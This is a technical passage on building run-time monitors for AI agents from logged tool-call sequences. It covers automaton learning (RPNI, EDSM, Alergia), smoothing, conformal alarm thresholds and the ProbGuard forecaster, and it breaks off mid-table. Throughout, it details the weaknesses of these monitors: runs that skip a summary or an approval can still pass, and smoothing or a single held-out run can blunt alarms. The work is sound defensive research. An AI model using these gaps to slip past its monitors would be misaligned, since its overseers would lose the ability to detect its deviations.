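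The resulting three-state automaton allows reads and searches in any order but allows send only directly after summary, a sensible rule about emails learned from one negative example. It also allows a run that writes a summary before reading anything, or one that reads forty tickets in a row, because no negative example rules these out.

The learned model also depends on whether we label unfinished runs. If we label only complete runs, the same ten traces and negative example give a model with two states, one before the summary and one after it. The first state has a loop for send, so an agent that goes from read to send would follow an existing transition. The monitor would detect that the run was unacceptable only when it ended, after the email had been sent.

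### EDSM and the weight of evidence

RPNI keeps the first merge that causes no conflict, but when there are few examples, many wrong merges cause no conflict. Each wrong merge also forces other merges and restricts later ones, so early mistakes spread. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) tries to avoid this by making the best-supported merges first. Rodney Price developed it for a contest in learning automata, which Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) describe in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*.

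In the reference version, the algorithm works in four steps.

1. Take every pair of states and work out all the merges that joining them would imply.
2. Give the pair one point for each label that the merge checks against another label and finds to agree. If any two labels conflict, rule the pair out.
3. Perform the merge with the highest score.
4. Recalculate the scores and repeat until no permitted merge remains.

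In the support agent's tree with the negative example, merging the start state with the state after read scores one point, because their transitions don't overlap and only the two states themselves are compared. Merging the state after read with the state after the first search scores six, because it combines nine states into three groups of three, with two checks per group. RPNI would begin with the one-point merge, and EDSM would begin with the six-point merge, which creates the search loop.

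Price's reasoning can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that one check exposes a wrong merge, *m* the number of merges, and *d* the desired probability that all of them are right. If the checks are independent, each merge needs

t = log(1 − d^(1/m)) / log(1 − p)

checks. For a 64-state automaton with two events, the faster version of the algorithm makes at most 65 merges. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.93, this gives about ten checks per merge. In practice, Lang and colleagues found it better to ignore the threshold and always perform the highest-scoring merge.

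The contest problems were random automata with two events and 64 to 512 states. The training sequences were labelled, and a solution had to classify at least 99 per cent of new sequences correctly. Price's method solved a 512-state problem with 60,000 training sequences, but nobody solved the 512-state problem with 32,500. In a later test on 1,000 random problems near the limit of what was solvable, the reference version solved 379. A faster version, which, like RPNI, considers only pairs of red and blue states, solved 311, and an older algorithm that merges in a fixed order solved 26.

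Small changes to the order of operations can decide whether the method works. In the faster version, if a blue state cannot be merged with any red state, the learner turns it red before performing any merge. When Lang and colleagues reversed this order on 100 problems, the median error rate rose from 0.4 to 39 per cent. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out that RPNI leaves the order of merges partly open. Two implementations of the same algorithm can therefore produce different automata from the same log.

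The contest data suited EDSM better than agent logs do, because the organisers had labelled the states of each automaton by tossing a fair coin, which produced plenty of negative examples. With only positive examples, no two labels can conflict, so no merge can fail. Textbook RPNI would merge each blue state into the start state until only one state was left, with a loop for every event. EDSM would merge in a different order but produce the same automaton. In Price's formula, *p* is then zero, and no number of checks is enough. The automaton collapses because nothing rules out a merge. Cho and colleagues attribute the collapse to scores of zero, but matching positive labels still earn points under the reference definition.

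One well-chosen negative example prevented the collapse for the support agent, but the resulting model was still very permissive. A team using these algorithms therefore needs a supply of realistic unacceptable runs. Failed runs in the log are not always suitable, because an agent can make an acceptable sequence of calls and still fail at its task.

### The algorithms on agent logs

Cho and colleagues compared these methods on twelve public datasets of agent runs, using 80 per cent of the runs for training and the rest for testing. They gave every method only positive examples. They also included Alergia, which merges states if the frequencies of what follows them are statistically compatible. The table gives the number of states for seven of the datasets, with the replay fitness on the test runs in brackets. An asterisk marks an RPNI run that reached its time limit of 120 seconds.

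| Dataset | Last event | Alergia | k-tails, *k* = 1 | k-tails, *k* = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 (0.999) | 35 (0.999) | 75 (0.996) | 333 (0.971) | 59,510* (0.646) |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 25 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) | 25 (1.000) | 164 (1.000) | 382 (1.000) |
| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 25 (1.000) | 45 (1.000) | 25 (0.996) | 1,544 (0.861) | 62,495* (0.742) |
| τ²-bench airline | 18 (1.000) | 23 (0.999) | 38 (0.973) | 732 (0.773) | 6,506* (0.844) |
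| τ²-bench telecom | 43 (1.000) | 75 (0.999) | 211 (0.930) | timed out | 63,897* (0.491) |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 8 (1.000) | 8 (1.000) | 35 (0.965) | 96 (0.905) | 476 (0.970) |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 7 (1.000) | 24 (0.999) | 70 (0.998) | 803 (0.969) | 21,255* (0.929) |

Across all twelve datasets, last-event merging gave 7 to 43 states and a fitness of at least 0.997. EDSM collapsed to one state with a fitness of 1.000 on every dataset with a listed EDSM result. That score is worthless because an automaton with one state and a loop for every event can follow any sequence of events.

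The comparison with RPNI produced enormous state counts, but it is not a fair test of RPNI with the negative examples it needs. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version, which they say cannot merge safely without negative examples and so stays close to the prefix tree. The textbook algorithm does the opposite and merges whenever nothing conflicts. At least nine of the twelve runs also hit the time limit, so their state counts are for unfinished automata. We can still use the results as a measure of how badly an almost unmerged tree generalizes.

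K-tails is a fairer comparison because it does not need negative examples, and its results show the same problem in milder form. Moving from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 increased the number of states on AgentNet from 25 to 1,544 and reduced fitness from 0.996 to 0.861. Deep in a prefix tree, many states lie on the path of a single run, so the log contains only one continuation for each. K-tails treats a continuation that happens to be missing from the log as a real difference between states, and a larger *k* produces more of these accidental differences.

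Alergia came closest to last-event merging, with almost identical fitness and one to six times as many states. The extra states may be useful if they separate situations in which the agent behaves differently, but fitness does not measure whether they do. On this evidence, last-event merging is the simplest method that can follow new runs reliably, but the evidence does not show that it is the best at detecting deviations.

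### One state per event

The last-event automaton has one state for each event in the alphabet, plus the start state, so alphabets of 6 to 42 events give automata with 7 to 43 states. Every state of the prefix tree except the start has exactly one incoming transition, which carries one event, and the learner groups the states by that event. A given event always leads to its own group, so the automaton is deterministic without any implied merges.

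A log of random sequences of the same events would give the same number of states, so regular agent behaviour does not explain why the automata are small, contrary to Cho and colleagues' explanation. Their state counts were identical across five random splits of each dataset, which shows only that every event appeared in the training part each time. Regular behaviour affects the number of transitions. Their coding-agent automaton has 24 events and 25 states, so it could have 600 transitions, but their calculations use 51.

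Since the state records only the last event, the automaton makes the same predictions as a bigram model, which estimates the next event from the previous one. Cho and colleagues checked this on all twelve datasets and found that the automaton's average surprise per event was within 0.0009 bits of that of a bigram model that treats the start of a run as a separate case.

Such a model keeps no record of events before the previous one. The support agent's summary state is the same whether the agent searched five times or not at all. If an agent must obtain approval before a payment and looks up an account in between, the automaton reaches the same state after the lookup with or without the approval. Two runs with the same events in a different order reach distinct states only if they end in different events, a condition that Cho and colleagues omit.

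How much a monitor loses this way depends on the agent. For three datasets, Cho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about the next event given one, two or three previous events. For the coding agent SWE-agent, a second event reduced it from 1.06 to 0.80 bits, about a quarter, and a third barely reduced it further. For SWE-smith, another coding dataset, it fell from 0.63 to 0.55 bits. For Mind2Web, the estimate rose from 0.74 to 0.79 bits. Extra information cannot increase the true uncertainty, so the rise probably comes from estimating many rare combinations from only 500 runs.

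These averages support one state per event as a reasonable default, and adding the second-last event to the context made Cho and colleagues' prediction of failed runs slightly worse. But rare dependencies have little effect on an average. If payments make up one event in a thousand, a model that ignores approvals will predict almost as well as one that takes them into account, yet it will miss every unapproved payment that follows a familiar step.

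An earlier abstract by Cho and colleagues, published by the machine-learning conference ICML, called the automaton "provably minimal". The current version rightly calls it compact instead. For the support agent, last-event merging gives five states, while k-tails with *k* = 1 gives four and allows exactly the same runs. The read and search states have the same transitions, so a minimal automaton would merge them. Keeping them separate may still be useful because the agent moves to summary more often after search than after read.

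### Choosing how far to merge

Building a last-event automaton on these datasets takes at most about a tenth of a second, so an engineer can easily build one, add versions with windows of two and three events, and test them all on held-out runs.

With too little merging, the automaton can follow every training run but has no transition for some step in many held-out runs. It also keeps gaining states as the log grows. In the two coding datasets, 82 per cent of runs took a path that no other run took, so a prefix tree could not follow most new runs to the end, even though their individual steps appear in the training runs.

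Low fitness can also come from a gap in the log. If we train on the support agent's first nine runs and hold out the tenth, the last-event automaton follows only two of the tenth run's five events, because no search follows another search in the training runs. A longer window would not help. When the last-event automaton stops at a step, it has no transition for that pair of events, either because the log never contained the pair or because a filter removed it. When only the automaton with the longer window stops, the window is a likely cause.

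Too much merging does not lower fitness. The extreme case is a model that accepts events in any order, called a flower model in process mining, a field that reconstructs business workflows from event logs. To detect excess merging, the engineer can shuffle the events within each held-out run and replay the shuffled runs. The events read, search, summary and send can occur in 24 orders. The five-state DFA allows only the logged one. The three-state automaton from RPNI allows six, because it requires only that send come directly after summary. The one-state automaton allows all 24.

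An automaton with more states is not necessarily stricter. RPNI's 382-state automaton for WebArena accepted 75.3 per cent of shuffled runs, while the 25-state automaton from last-event merging accepted 0.02 per cent.

However, shuffling is a weak test for long runs. A run of 20 events has 19 adjacent pairs. If each pair in a shuffled run independently had an even chance of being allowed, only about one run in 500,000 would pass, even though the automaton allowed half of all possible steps. Shuffling also breaks trivial patterns. Where tool replies are separate events, a shuffled run can be identified by a reply that comes before its call, without any knowledge of how the agent works.

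Cho and colleagues ran a more revealing test by altering single events in their test runs and replaying them through the last-event automata. Across seven datasets, the automata rejected 93 to 100 per cent of runs with two neighbouring events swapped, but only 61 to 98 per cent of runs with one event deleted. The lowest figure was for the telecom agent, where 39 per cent of runs with a deleted event still passed. Accepting some of these runs is correct, because deleting the last event leaves a valid unfinished run. Others resemble the attack in which an agent skips its summary, and they pass whenever the event after the gap directly follows the event before it somewhere in the log.

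More detail does not always improve detection either. On the logs of a distributed file system, Verwer and Hammerschmidt found that smaller automata detected anomalies better, though they were harder to interpret. The engineer should therefore choose the window by testing it on the deviations that matter for the particular agent. For the support agent, the engineer could delete the summary from every held-out run. For an agent that makes payments, a better test would be to delete the approval but keep the account lookup, because a last-event automaton may follow the altered run to the end while one with a longer window stops at the payment.

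## Learning how likely each step is

An automaton without probabilities treats a step the agent took once the same as one it took a thousand times. Adding a probability to each transition lets a monitor also detect a run that follows only known transitions but takes several rare ones. The counts used to estimate these probabilities can also help determine which states to merge during learning.

### Counting and smoothing

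In the running example, counting gave a probability of 4/10 for the step from read to search and 1/5 for the step from search to search. These proportions make the logged runs as probable as possible. But the estimate of 1/5 is based on a single repeated search, and a 95 per cent interval for it runs from about 3 to 53 per cent.

Simple proportions give a probability of zero to every step missing from the log. One such step makes the surprise of the whole run infinite, however ordinary the rest of it is. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant α to every count, including the zeros. If the agent left a state *n* times and *k* different events could come next, an event seen *c* times gets the probability

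(c + α) / (n + αk).

Add-one smoothing sets α to 1. After read, the counts for summary, search, read and send are 6, 4, 0 and 0, so the smoothed probabilities are 7/14, 5/14, 1/14 and 1/14. The step from read to send never occurred, yet it now has a probability of about 7 per cent.

Smoothing every state in this way can hide the deviation that the monitor should find. The attack, which skips the summary (read, send), then has a total surprise of 4.16 bits, while the run from the training log with two searches has 5.20 bits. By this measure, the attack looks more normal than the logged run.

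More data reduces the problem. With a thousand runs in the same proportions, the unseen step would get a probability of 1/1,004, or about 0.1 per cent. Setting α to 0.01 has about the same effect on the original ten runs. The problem grows with the number of possible events. With 42 possible events and α set to 1, if the agent had left a state ten times, always by one of the same two events, 77 per cent of the probability would go to steps never seen from that state.

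Whether to smooth depends on the purpose. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that estimates how likely an agent is to finish its task within a given number of steps. It uses add-one smoothing because a step missing from a small log may still happen. The smoothed values are what someone would expect after seeing the log if they had first considered every possible set of probabilities equally likely. That assumption fits a support agent poorly, since nobody expects it to be as likely to send an email as to search. Koohestani and colleagues leave their counts unsmoothed so that unobserved transitions stay absent from the model. An engineer can also combine the two approaches by reporting unobserved transitions separately and using smoothed probabilities only to score the rest of the run.

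### Alergia

Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published Alergia in 1994. Like RPNI, it works through the prefix tree and tries to merge each blue state with a red one, but it needs no negative examples, because a clear difference in frequencies can rule out a merge.

1. Build the prefix tree and record for each state how many traces reached it, how many left it by each event and how many ended there.
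2. Take the blue state nearest the start and compare it with each red state. For every event, compare the proportions of traces that left the two states by that event, and also compare the proportions that ended there. Then do the same for each pair of successors that the two states reach by the same event, and so on down the tree.
3. If every comparison passes, merge the two states and add up the counts. If the blue state fails against every red state, colour it red, as in RPNI.
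4. When no blue states remain, turn the counts into probabilities.

The comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a proportion in a sample is likely to lie from the true probability. Suppose *f*₁ of the *n*₁ traces that reached one state left it by a certain event, and *f*₂ of *n*₂ did so at the other state. As Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, state the test, the proportions are compatible if

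|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/ε)),

where ε is the significance level.

In a larger example log, the support agent went on to summary in 60 of 100 cases after read, but in only 9 of 25 after its first search. At a significance level of 0.05, the last factor in the formula is 1.358. The table compares this log with one ten times as large.

| Traces through the two states | Proportions | Difference | Bound | Result |
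|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 25 | 0.60 and 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.407 | compatible |
| 1,000 and 250 | 0.60 and 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.129 | stay apart |

If the other comparisons also pass, the algorithm merges the states when it learns from the smaller log. The merged state gives summary a probability of 69/125, or 0.55, which is too low after a read and too high after a search. The test would begin to separate the states once the log was about 2.9 times its original size.

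Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that two states are equivalent. At this significance level, the bound for two states that occurred seven times each is above 1, so they will pass even if one always led to send and the other never did. The level ε limits the chance that the test will wrongly keep equivalent states apart, but not the chance that it will wrongly merge different ones. Wrong merges worry a monitor's designer more because they can add paths to the model that the agent never took.

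Lowering ε widens the bound and so produces more merges, even though a lower value sounds stricter. Verwer and Hammerschmidt give an example with 20 traces that all begin with event a and end with event b. Alergia merges everything into one state at their program's default level of 0.01, but recovers the right automaton at 0.95. Logs this small are realistic for agents. In ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave Alergia 20 runs per task.

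Mao and colleagues also require two states to have the same label before they can merge. If the label is the last event, the ten-run log gives the five-state chain from the running example, because its counts are too small to keep states with the same label apart. With these labels, the method can never produce fewer states than last-event merging, which would explain why Alergia's automata were at least as large on the agent logs that Cho and colleagues tested.

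### Whether one step of memory is enough

In a first-order chain over events, the next step depends only on the last event. A second-order chain uses the last two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between them with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which weighs a better fit against the extra parameters it costs:

ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁).

Here *k* is the number of parameters, ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole log, and the subscripts stand for the order of the chain. A positive result favours the first-order chain.

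On the ten-run log, the second-order chain distinguishes the first search from the second, which raises ℓ by 0.25. It needs eight parameters instead of six, if we count each transition as one. ΔAIC is then 3.5, so AIC selects the simpler chain. With a hundred runs in the same proportions, ΔAIC would be −1.1 and AIC would select the second-order chain. AIC may therefore select the simpler chain only because the log is short.

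TraceToChain combines AIC with a check on the number of steps that successful runs take. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied both to 15 sets of simulated traces from a second-order process. The check on run lengths rejected none of the first-order models, while AIC rejected all of them. A chain can evidently predict how long runs will last and still be wrong about the order of their steps. AIC was used only to compare one step of memory with two, so it would not detect an approval that matters ten steps later.

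### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

The probability of a second search depends on both how often a search finds nothing and how often the agent tries again when that happens. A Markov decision process separates the two. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability for each possible response to an action, but no probabilities for the agent's choice of action. Adding a rule for choosing actions turns it into an ordinary Markov chain.

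Suppose the support agent's log also recorded search results, and that four of the five searches found an article. The decision process then gives a search an 80 per cent chance of success. If the knowledge base breaks down and every search comes back empty, repeated searches become common, and a chain over tool names will give these runs a low probability without showing why. With the decision process, an engineer can see that the search results have changed. If the agent still reacts to an empty result as it did before, the fault is in the knowledge base.

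A Markov chain is enough to judge whether a run as a whole is usual, as long as the tools respond much as they did when the logs were made. A decision process is needed to tell an unusual choice by the agent from an unusual response from a tool, or to work out what could happen if the agent chose differently than usual. For example, Koohestani and colleagues use one to calculate the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all the tool choices the model allows.

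A monitor that scores runs with a decision process can miss unusual actions. Koohestani and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the responses given the agent's actions, so the score does not reflect how unusual the actions themselves were. If the agent went straight from read to send in one run out of a thousand, and the email always went through, that step has a probability of 1 and a surprise of zero. To score the choice as well, the monitor has to multiply by the share of cases in which the agent chose that action in that state. Here the share is 0.001, which adds about 10 bits of surprise.

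Mao and colleagues extended Alergia to decision processes with IoAlergia, which compares responses separately for each action. Two states can therefore merge even if the agent tends to choose different actions in them. To choose ε, they tried a range of values and kept the model with the best balance of fit and size. They tested the method on simulated slot machines. For a machine with 437 states, 5,832 runs gave a model with 436 states and 23,246 runs gave one with 437. For a machine with 1,727 states, it took about 72,000 runs to get a model with the same number of states.

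With unlimited data, IoAlergia finds the right structure if every action keeps being tried in every state. The slot-machine player met this condition by choosing at random. A deployed agent doesn't choose at random, so its logs contain plenty of data on how tools respond to its usual calls but almost none on how they respond to other calls.

The guarantee also assumes that the observed sequence of actions and responses determines the state. Mao and colleagues broke this assumption by giving one reel of a slot machine two identical-looking bar symbols that led to different odds on the other reels. The learned models still estimated the overall winnings well, but they got individual steps wrong. From one position, the true chance of three bars on the next spin was 0.30, but the models' estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. From another, the true chance was 0.04, and the estimates ranged from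 0.06 to 0.09. An agent's unlogged reasoning could similarly distort the estimated step probabilities, which a monitor that scores single steps relies on.

In such cases IoAlergia can learn only an approximation, often with more states than the real process (*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, 2021). The alternative is to fit a model with hidden states, whose number the engineer chooses in advance. The monitor may then be unable to tell which state the model is in, which makes an alarm harder to trace to a particular step.

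### Surprise per run and per step

The surprise of a run is the sum of the surprises of its steps, so it grows with length even when nothing unusual happens. Runs of the coding agent SWE-agent averaged 1.06 bits of surprise per event, so an ordinary run of 20 events totals about 21 bits and one of 100 events about 106. Any fixed limit on the total would flag long runs for their length and miss unusual short ones.

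Dividing by the number of events makes runs of different lengths comparable. It also corrects the ranking in the smoothed example, where the run that skips the summary has 2.08 bits per event and the run with two searches has 1.04.

The average surprise can also miss problems. In a run of 100 events, a single step with a surprise of 10 bits raises the average by only about 0.09 bits, so the monitor should also check each step separately. An agent that gets stuck may even lower the average. If it keeps alternating between editing a file and running a test, and each of these steps has a probability of 0.9, then each has a surprise of only 0.15 bits. To catch this, the monitor needs a separate check on the length of the run.

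A run's final length is unknown while it is still in progress, so Koohestani and colleagues compare runs at checkpoints, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps. At each checkpoint they compare the run's total surprise so far with the totals that earlier runs had reached at the same point, leaving out runs that ended sooner. The alarm threshold can then differ between checkpoints. At late checkpoints only the longest earlier runs remain, and these may be few and atypical.

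### FlexFringe on ordinary software logs

Verwer and Hammerschmidt's open-source program FlexFringe applies these methods to ordinary software logs. Its users can exchange the rule for merging states without touching the rest of the program. Four of the available rules use probabilities:

- Alergia's rule tests every pair of states separately. One merge can imply hundreds of others, so a few tests may fail by chance and block a correct merge.
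- The likelihood-ratio rule makes one test for the whole merge, including the implied ones. It asks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would explain, given the number of transitions saved.
- The MDI rule calculates how much further the merge moves the model from the logged data for each transition it saves, and rejects the merge if this exceeds a limit.
- The AIC rule accepts a merge if the number of transitions saved is greater than the drop in ℓ. It has no significance level to set.

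It is hard to decide whether to merge rare states because there is little evidence either way. FlexFringe can merge the most frequent states first, set aside states that few traces reach, and pool the counts of rare events. Verwer and Hammerschmidt tested these changes on 48 problems from a 2012 contest in learning the probabilities of sequences, where lower scores are better. On one of the problems that the original Alergia handled worst, the changes lowered the score from 76.53 to 31.84. A perfect model would have scored 31.81.

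They then tried to detect anomalies in the logs of HDFS, a distributed file system, after training on 4,855 normal traces. The program raised an alarm if a new trace needed a transition missing from the model or ended in a state where no training trace had ended. The program had used probabilities to decide which states to merge, but not to raise alarms. They compared it with DeepLog, a neural network from 2017. F1, in the last column, combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found.

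| Detector | False alarms among 553,366 normal traces | Missed among 16,838 anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexFringe, AIC rule | 4,132 | 1 | 0.89 |
| FlexFringe, likelihood-ratio rule | 330 | 624 | 0.97 |
| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |

The likelihood-ratio model used a very low significance level (10⁻¹⁵), so it merged far more states and allowed loops that are probably impossible in the real system. It had the best F1 score but missed 624 anomalies, while the AIC model missed one. The AIC model may be the better choice for a monitor that guards against rare, serious failures, since its false alarm rate was still only 0.75 per cent. Verwer and Hammerschmidt also turned to the likelihood-ratio model after examining the AIC model's errors on the test data, so its narrow lead over DeepLog does not come from a fully independent test.

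Each trace follows a single path through the automaton, which made it possible to find the step where each of the AIC model's false alarms arose. Four kinds of false alarm were common.

The training traces passed through one early state 1,257 times and always continued with the same event, but 63 test traces continued with a different one. Other test traces contained events that never occurred in training. Verwer and Hammerschmidt argue that both kinds are real anomalies that the dataset wrongly labels as normal. Both do deviate from the training traces, but rarity alone doesn't make them faults.

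The other two kinds were the model's mistakes. Some traces repeated events in ways that the model had not learned to allow. Others had the same events as the training traces but in a rare order. HDFS runs some operations in parallel, so their log entries can appear in almost any order. An automaton needs a separate state for every set of operations already completed. In one case, the trace reached a state that had occurred only 20 times in training and lacked the necessary transition. Swapping the last two events would have led to a state that had occurred 634 times.

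The same thing can happen with an agent that may check a customer's address, order and payment in any sequence. A model needs 8 states to track which of the three checks are complete. With ten checks it would need 1,024, most of which would rarely or never appear in a normal log. Last-event merging avoids the extra states, but then the model doesn't record whether all the checks took place.

Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022), in *Learning State Machines to Monitor and Detect Anomalies on a Kubernetes Cluster*, used FlexFringe on records of network traffic between the services of a cloud system and treated traces with a low probability as suspicious. They report an F1 of 0.982 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and malicious data) of 99.2 per cent. They launched the attacks themselves on a test cluster, so the figures may not hold for an attacker who tries to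 imitate normal traffic.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues and Cho and colleagues have since applied Alergia to agent logs, but neither group used it to detect attacks.

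## Deciding at run time that a system has deviated

The monitor follows each new run through the learned model. It can raise an alarm when the model has no transition for the next step, when the run has become too unlikely under the model, or when the model predicts a high chance of reaching a bad state. Koohestani and colleagues' TriCEGAR prototype supports all three.

### Missing steps and surprising runs

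The missing-step rule has no threshold to set. It raises an alarm as soon as the support agent goes from read to send.

A run with four searches doesn't break this rule, because the automaton has a loop for repeated searches. The Markov chain gives the run a probability of 0.4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.00256, or 8.61 bits of surprise.

| Event | Probability of the step | Surprise (bits) | Running total (bits) |
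|---|---|---|---|
| read | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| search | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| search | 0.2 | 2.32 | 3.64 |
| search | 0.2 | 2.32 | 5.97 |
| search | 0.2 | 2.32 | 8.29 |
| summary | 0.8 | 0.32 | 8.61 |
| send | 1 | 0 | 8.61 |

With a limit of 7 bits on the total, the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth search. A run with three searches ends at 6.29 bits and passes. A limit of 5 bits on each step would flag neither run, since no step exceeds 2.32 bits.

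If the chain is right, the 7-bit limit would flag about 0.3 per cent of normal runs (0.4 × 0.2³), which are those with four or more searches. But the 0.2 is very uncertain because the log contains only one repeated search. Across its 95 per cent interval, the share of flagged runs ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100, so it is safer to set the limit from the scores of real runs.

### Setting the limit on held-out runs

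The engineer sets aside 99 normal runs that were not used to learn the model and scores each one. The monitor flags a new run only if it scores higher than all 99. If the new run is also normal and the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then each run has the same chance of scoring highest. The monitor therefore flags the new run with a probability of at most 1 in 100, and ties can only lower that probability.

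The false alarm rate is at most 1 per cent even if the model is inaccurate, but the monitor then detects fewer bad runs.

Statisticians call the general form of this method conformal outlier detection. With *n* held-out runs, a new run gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and the monitor flags it if p is no greater than the chosen rate β. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A rate of 1 per cent therefore needs at least 99 held-out runs, and a rate of 0.1 per cent needs 999. With only ten, the lowest possible rate is 9 per cent. If the scores have no ties, the false alarm rate also has a lower limit, which *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives as β(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number and divided by n + 1. For 99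 runs and β = 0.01 the two limits coincide at exactly 1 per cent.

The 1 per cent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have drawn, but the monitor compares every new run with the one set actually drawn. If that set's scores are low, the p-values of all new runs tend to be too small, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For independent runs without ties, the chance that the monitor's actual false alarm rate exceeds 2 per cent is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent, the engineer needs 299 runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* develops corrected p-values for this purpose.

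Exchangeability fails easily with agents. It fails if someone changes the prompt, the tools or the language model after the held-out runs, or if those runs come from a quiet month and the new ones from a busy one. It also fails if the engineer held out only runs that ended successfully, because normal use includes runs that don't. Ninety-nine runs from three customers may be little better than three runs if each customer always asks for the same thing. Reusing the training runs as held-out runs makes the limit too low, because the model was fitted to them and so they score as less surprising than new ones.

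A held-out run that contains a transition missing from the model has infinite surprise, and no new run can score higher. One such run among the 99 would therefore disable the alarm completely. The engineer can use a separate alarm for missing transitions, but its false alarms add to the 1 per cent.

How often the monitor checks can also affect the number of false alarms. The running total of surprise never falls, so checking it after every step causes no more false alarms than checking it once at the end of the run. But the average surprise per event can rise above the limit and fall back again, so a long run has many chances to set off the alarm. For the average, the engineer should record the highest value reached during each held-out run.

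### Forecasting a bad state with ProbGuard

ProbGuard, a monitor first posted in 2025 as Pro2Guard, estimates how dangerous a run is rather than how unusual it is. Someone must first define what counts as dangerous.

One of ProbGuard's examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The rule contains three predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each is true or false, and a state of the model is one combination of these values, so there are at most eight states. ProbGuard collects runs before deployment, translates them into sequences of these states and counts the transitions. It applies add-one smoothing only to transitions that an engineer has declared possible, and gives all others a probability of zero.

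ProbGuard then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. This probability is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a state from which the agent can never reach an unsafe one. In every other state *s* it is the average over the possible next states *t*, weighted by their probabilities:

safe(s) = Σ P(s, t) × safe(t).

Suppose the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. The agent next turns the stove off for good with probability 0.7 or leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks the rule. Then safe(kitchen) = 0.7 + 0.3 × safe(outside), and safe(outside) = 0.5 × safe(kitchen). Solving these gives safe(kitchen) ≈ 0.82 and safe(outside) ≈ 0.41.

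ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. In this example, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on if θ is 0.9, when the agent leaves the kitchen if θ is 0.5, and only after the violation if θ is 0.3.

Some rules have deadlines, such as that a car must move off within ten seconds of the light turning green if nothing is in its way. ProbGuard handles these by adding a small automaton that starts counting down when the light changes and enters a violation state at zero. The model then tracks the countdown together with the predicates.

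An intervention can stop the agent, ask a person, call a planning program or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning names the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that triggered it. The agent can ignore the warning.

TriCEGAR's forecast is more lenient than ProbGuard's, which assumes that the agent will behave as it usually does. Koohestani and colleagues propose a warning when the lowest probability of failure over all tool choices passes a threshold, so the monitor warns only when failure is likely even if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on.

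A forecast also needs training runs that contain violations. None of the support agent's ten runs contains an email without a summary, so with unsmoothed counts the forecast risk of that violation is zero until it happens. If the engineer smooths the counts, the risk comes entirely from the small counts that the engineer added.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee requires

ProbGuard comes with a guarantee of the "probably approximately correct" kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe differs from the true one by no more than ε. To obtain it, the learner keeps collecting runs until each state has at least

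n = (1.1 × B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [¼ − (m − ⅔ε)²]

visits. Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and *m* is the largest distance between ½ and the observed share of any transition out of the state. B measures how strongly small errors in single transitions affect the final forecast. For eight states, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the formula asks for about 350 visits to each state in the worst case. The number grows with the square of B.

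For the household agent, B ranged from 1 to 481, and ProbGuard puts the requirement at 530 to about 100,000 runs. A simulated car would need 10 million to 100 million runs because it rarely changes state. For the car, ProbGuard drops smoothing and gives a weaker guarantee, which applies only to the single probability the monitor uses and requires 185 to 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so neither guarantee covers any of the published results.

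Even with enough runs, the estimate is reliable only if three other conditions hold. The next state must depend only on the current one, so the predicates must include everything relevant to the risk. The transitions declared impossible must actually be impossible. The training runs must resemble deployment, but by default ProbGuard draws their inputs uniformly, and few users choose inputs that way. An error of 0.1 is also large for a strict threshold. If θ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, the true probability may be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, so it could be above or below the threshold.

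### How well the forecasts worked

ProbGuard's developers tested it on seven driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and it warned before the violation every time. With the threshold θ at 0.3, the warning came an average of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario, and in three scenarios the average was under a second. At the same threshold, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives from six other scenarios.

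Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 100 per cent at θ = 0.7. The 38.66-second figure comes from θ = 0.7, where every safe drive was flagged. An alarm that went off at the start of every journey would give at least as much warning. Only the results at θ = 0.3 are evidence of useful prediction.

The household test used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.63 per cent of runs were unsafe and 59.38 per cent completed their task.

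| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
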